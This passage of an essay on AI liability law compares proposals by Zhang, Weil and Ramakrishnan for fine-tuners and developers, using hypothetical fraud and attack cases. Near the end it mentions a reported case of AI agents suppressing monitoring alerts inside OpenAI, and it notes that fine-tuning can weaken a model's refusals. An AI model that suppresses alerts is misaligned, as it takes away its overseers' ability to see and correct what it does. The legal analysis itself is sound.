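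*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies these principles to the companies that program, fine-tune and implement AI systems. It recommends that courts consider each party's expertise, the stage at which precautions would be most efficient, the system's setting, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each party took part in the harmful outcome. In the bank-letter case, most of these factors favour suing the company that sold the assistant, because it knew the setting and could have checked its subscribers. If the developer's engineers had helped design the product, the case against the developer would be much stronger.

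The comparison with steel is limited because a ladder maker can test steel, whose properties are well known, while the company selling the assistant faces the limits on testing described earlier. A rule that protects suppliers because their customers are competent to judge the component works badly when the supplier withholds the information customers need to judge it.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, when it changes the model's behavior and risks. She proposes that liability follow control over the model's abilities, and that the fine-tuner's duty of care last throughout the fine-tuning process. Separate rules would cover liability for data. Courts would judge by an objective standard whether a fine-tuner should have foreseen new abilities, and fine-tuners would have to disclose risks and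 keep records.

The objective standard would matter most to the bank-letter firm. It may not have known that training on polite letters could weaken a model's refusals, but after the experiments described earlier, a court could reasonably find that a commercial fine-tuner should have known. The duty to keep records would also give the pensioners' lawyers better evidence than the letters alone.

Zhang's proposal fits a firm that sells fine-tuned models better than a student who publishes one. It could also favor developers too much. If courts focused on whoever trained the model last, a developer might release a model with fragile safeguards and leave the fine-tuner to pay when they failed. To prevent this, courts would have to hold the developer separately at fault for failing to warn about the weakness.

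Gabriel Weil argues for putting more of the cost on developers, through strict liability for advanced AI combined with punitive damages. He worries that negligence claims usually depend on showing that a company skipped a specific precaution, and with a poorly understood technology, nobody may know which precaution would have worked. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm either way, so it has a reason to look for better precautions or to hold back.

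He proposes punitive damages for disasters that no company could afford to pay for. Suppose a certain kind of failure normally does $1 million of damage, but one time in 10,000 it causes a $1 trillion disaster. Ordinary damages would make the developer pay for the small failures, but it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the large one. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million per failure, so a court could add that amount in punitive damages each time a small failure occurred. The attack on Hugging Face could be such a case, if somebody could estimate how likely it was to have been much worse. That estimate would be extremely uncertain, and it would determine nearly all of what the developer owed.

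In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead, arguing in part that developers receive only some of the benefits of their models. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to society, earns its developer $10 million and leads to $20 million of misuse that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Society gains $80 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million and wouldn't release the model. Under negligence the developer would pay only if it had been careless, so the victims would bear the $20 million. The argument is strongest for free open-weight models, which may earn their developers nothing directly.

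He also doubts that product liability covers enough, because it may not extend to open-source release, private access or a developer's internal use of its models. The Hugging Face attack came from internal testing, so a claimant who had to identify a defective product on sale would have struggled.

Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law in two ways. Courts would compensate economic and emotional injuries as well as physical ones when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A jury could also infer carelessness, without further proof of what the developer did wrong, when a model's behavior resembles a crime or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. Hugging Face would benefit from both changes. The pensioners might not, because the model only wrote a letter that looked like ordinary business, and a human typist who didn't know about the fraud wouldn't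 have committed a serious wrong by typing it.

His most worrying point is that every kind of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, because investigations create records that claimants can use to show what the developer knew. Society depends heavily on the labs to discover what their own models can do, so he thinks liability by itself is inadequate and in some respects perverse.

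The California case gives some support to this worry. According to Boone, Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later on why more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another lab might read the complaint and advise against publishing similar work. But Bonta also attacks OpenAI for disclosing too little, so withholding such work is also risky, at least for a company that has promised the public close monitoring.

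Courts could hold developers responsible for what they should have found out, but when a lab hasn't investigated, often nobody outside it can judge what it should have found. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure labs investigate. If the law required the developer to test how ordinary fine-tuning affects its model's refusals, the pensioners' lawyers could ask for the results, and a developer that had none would already have broken the law.
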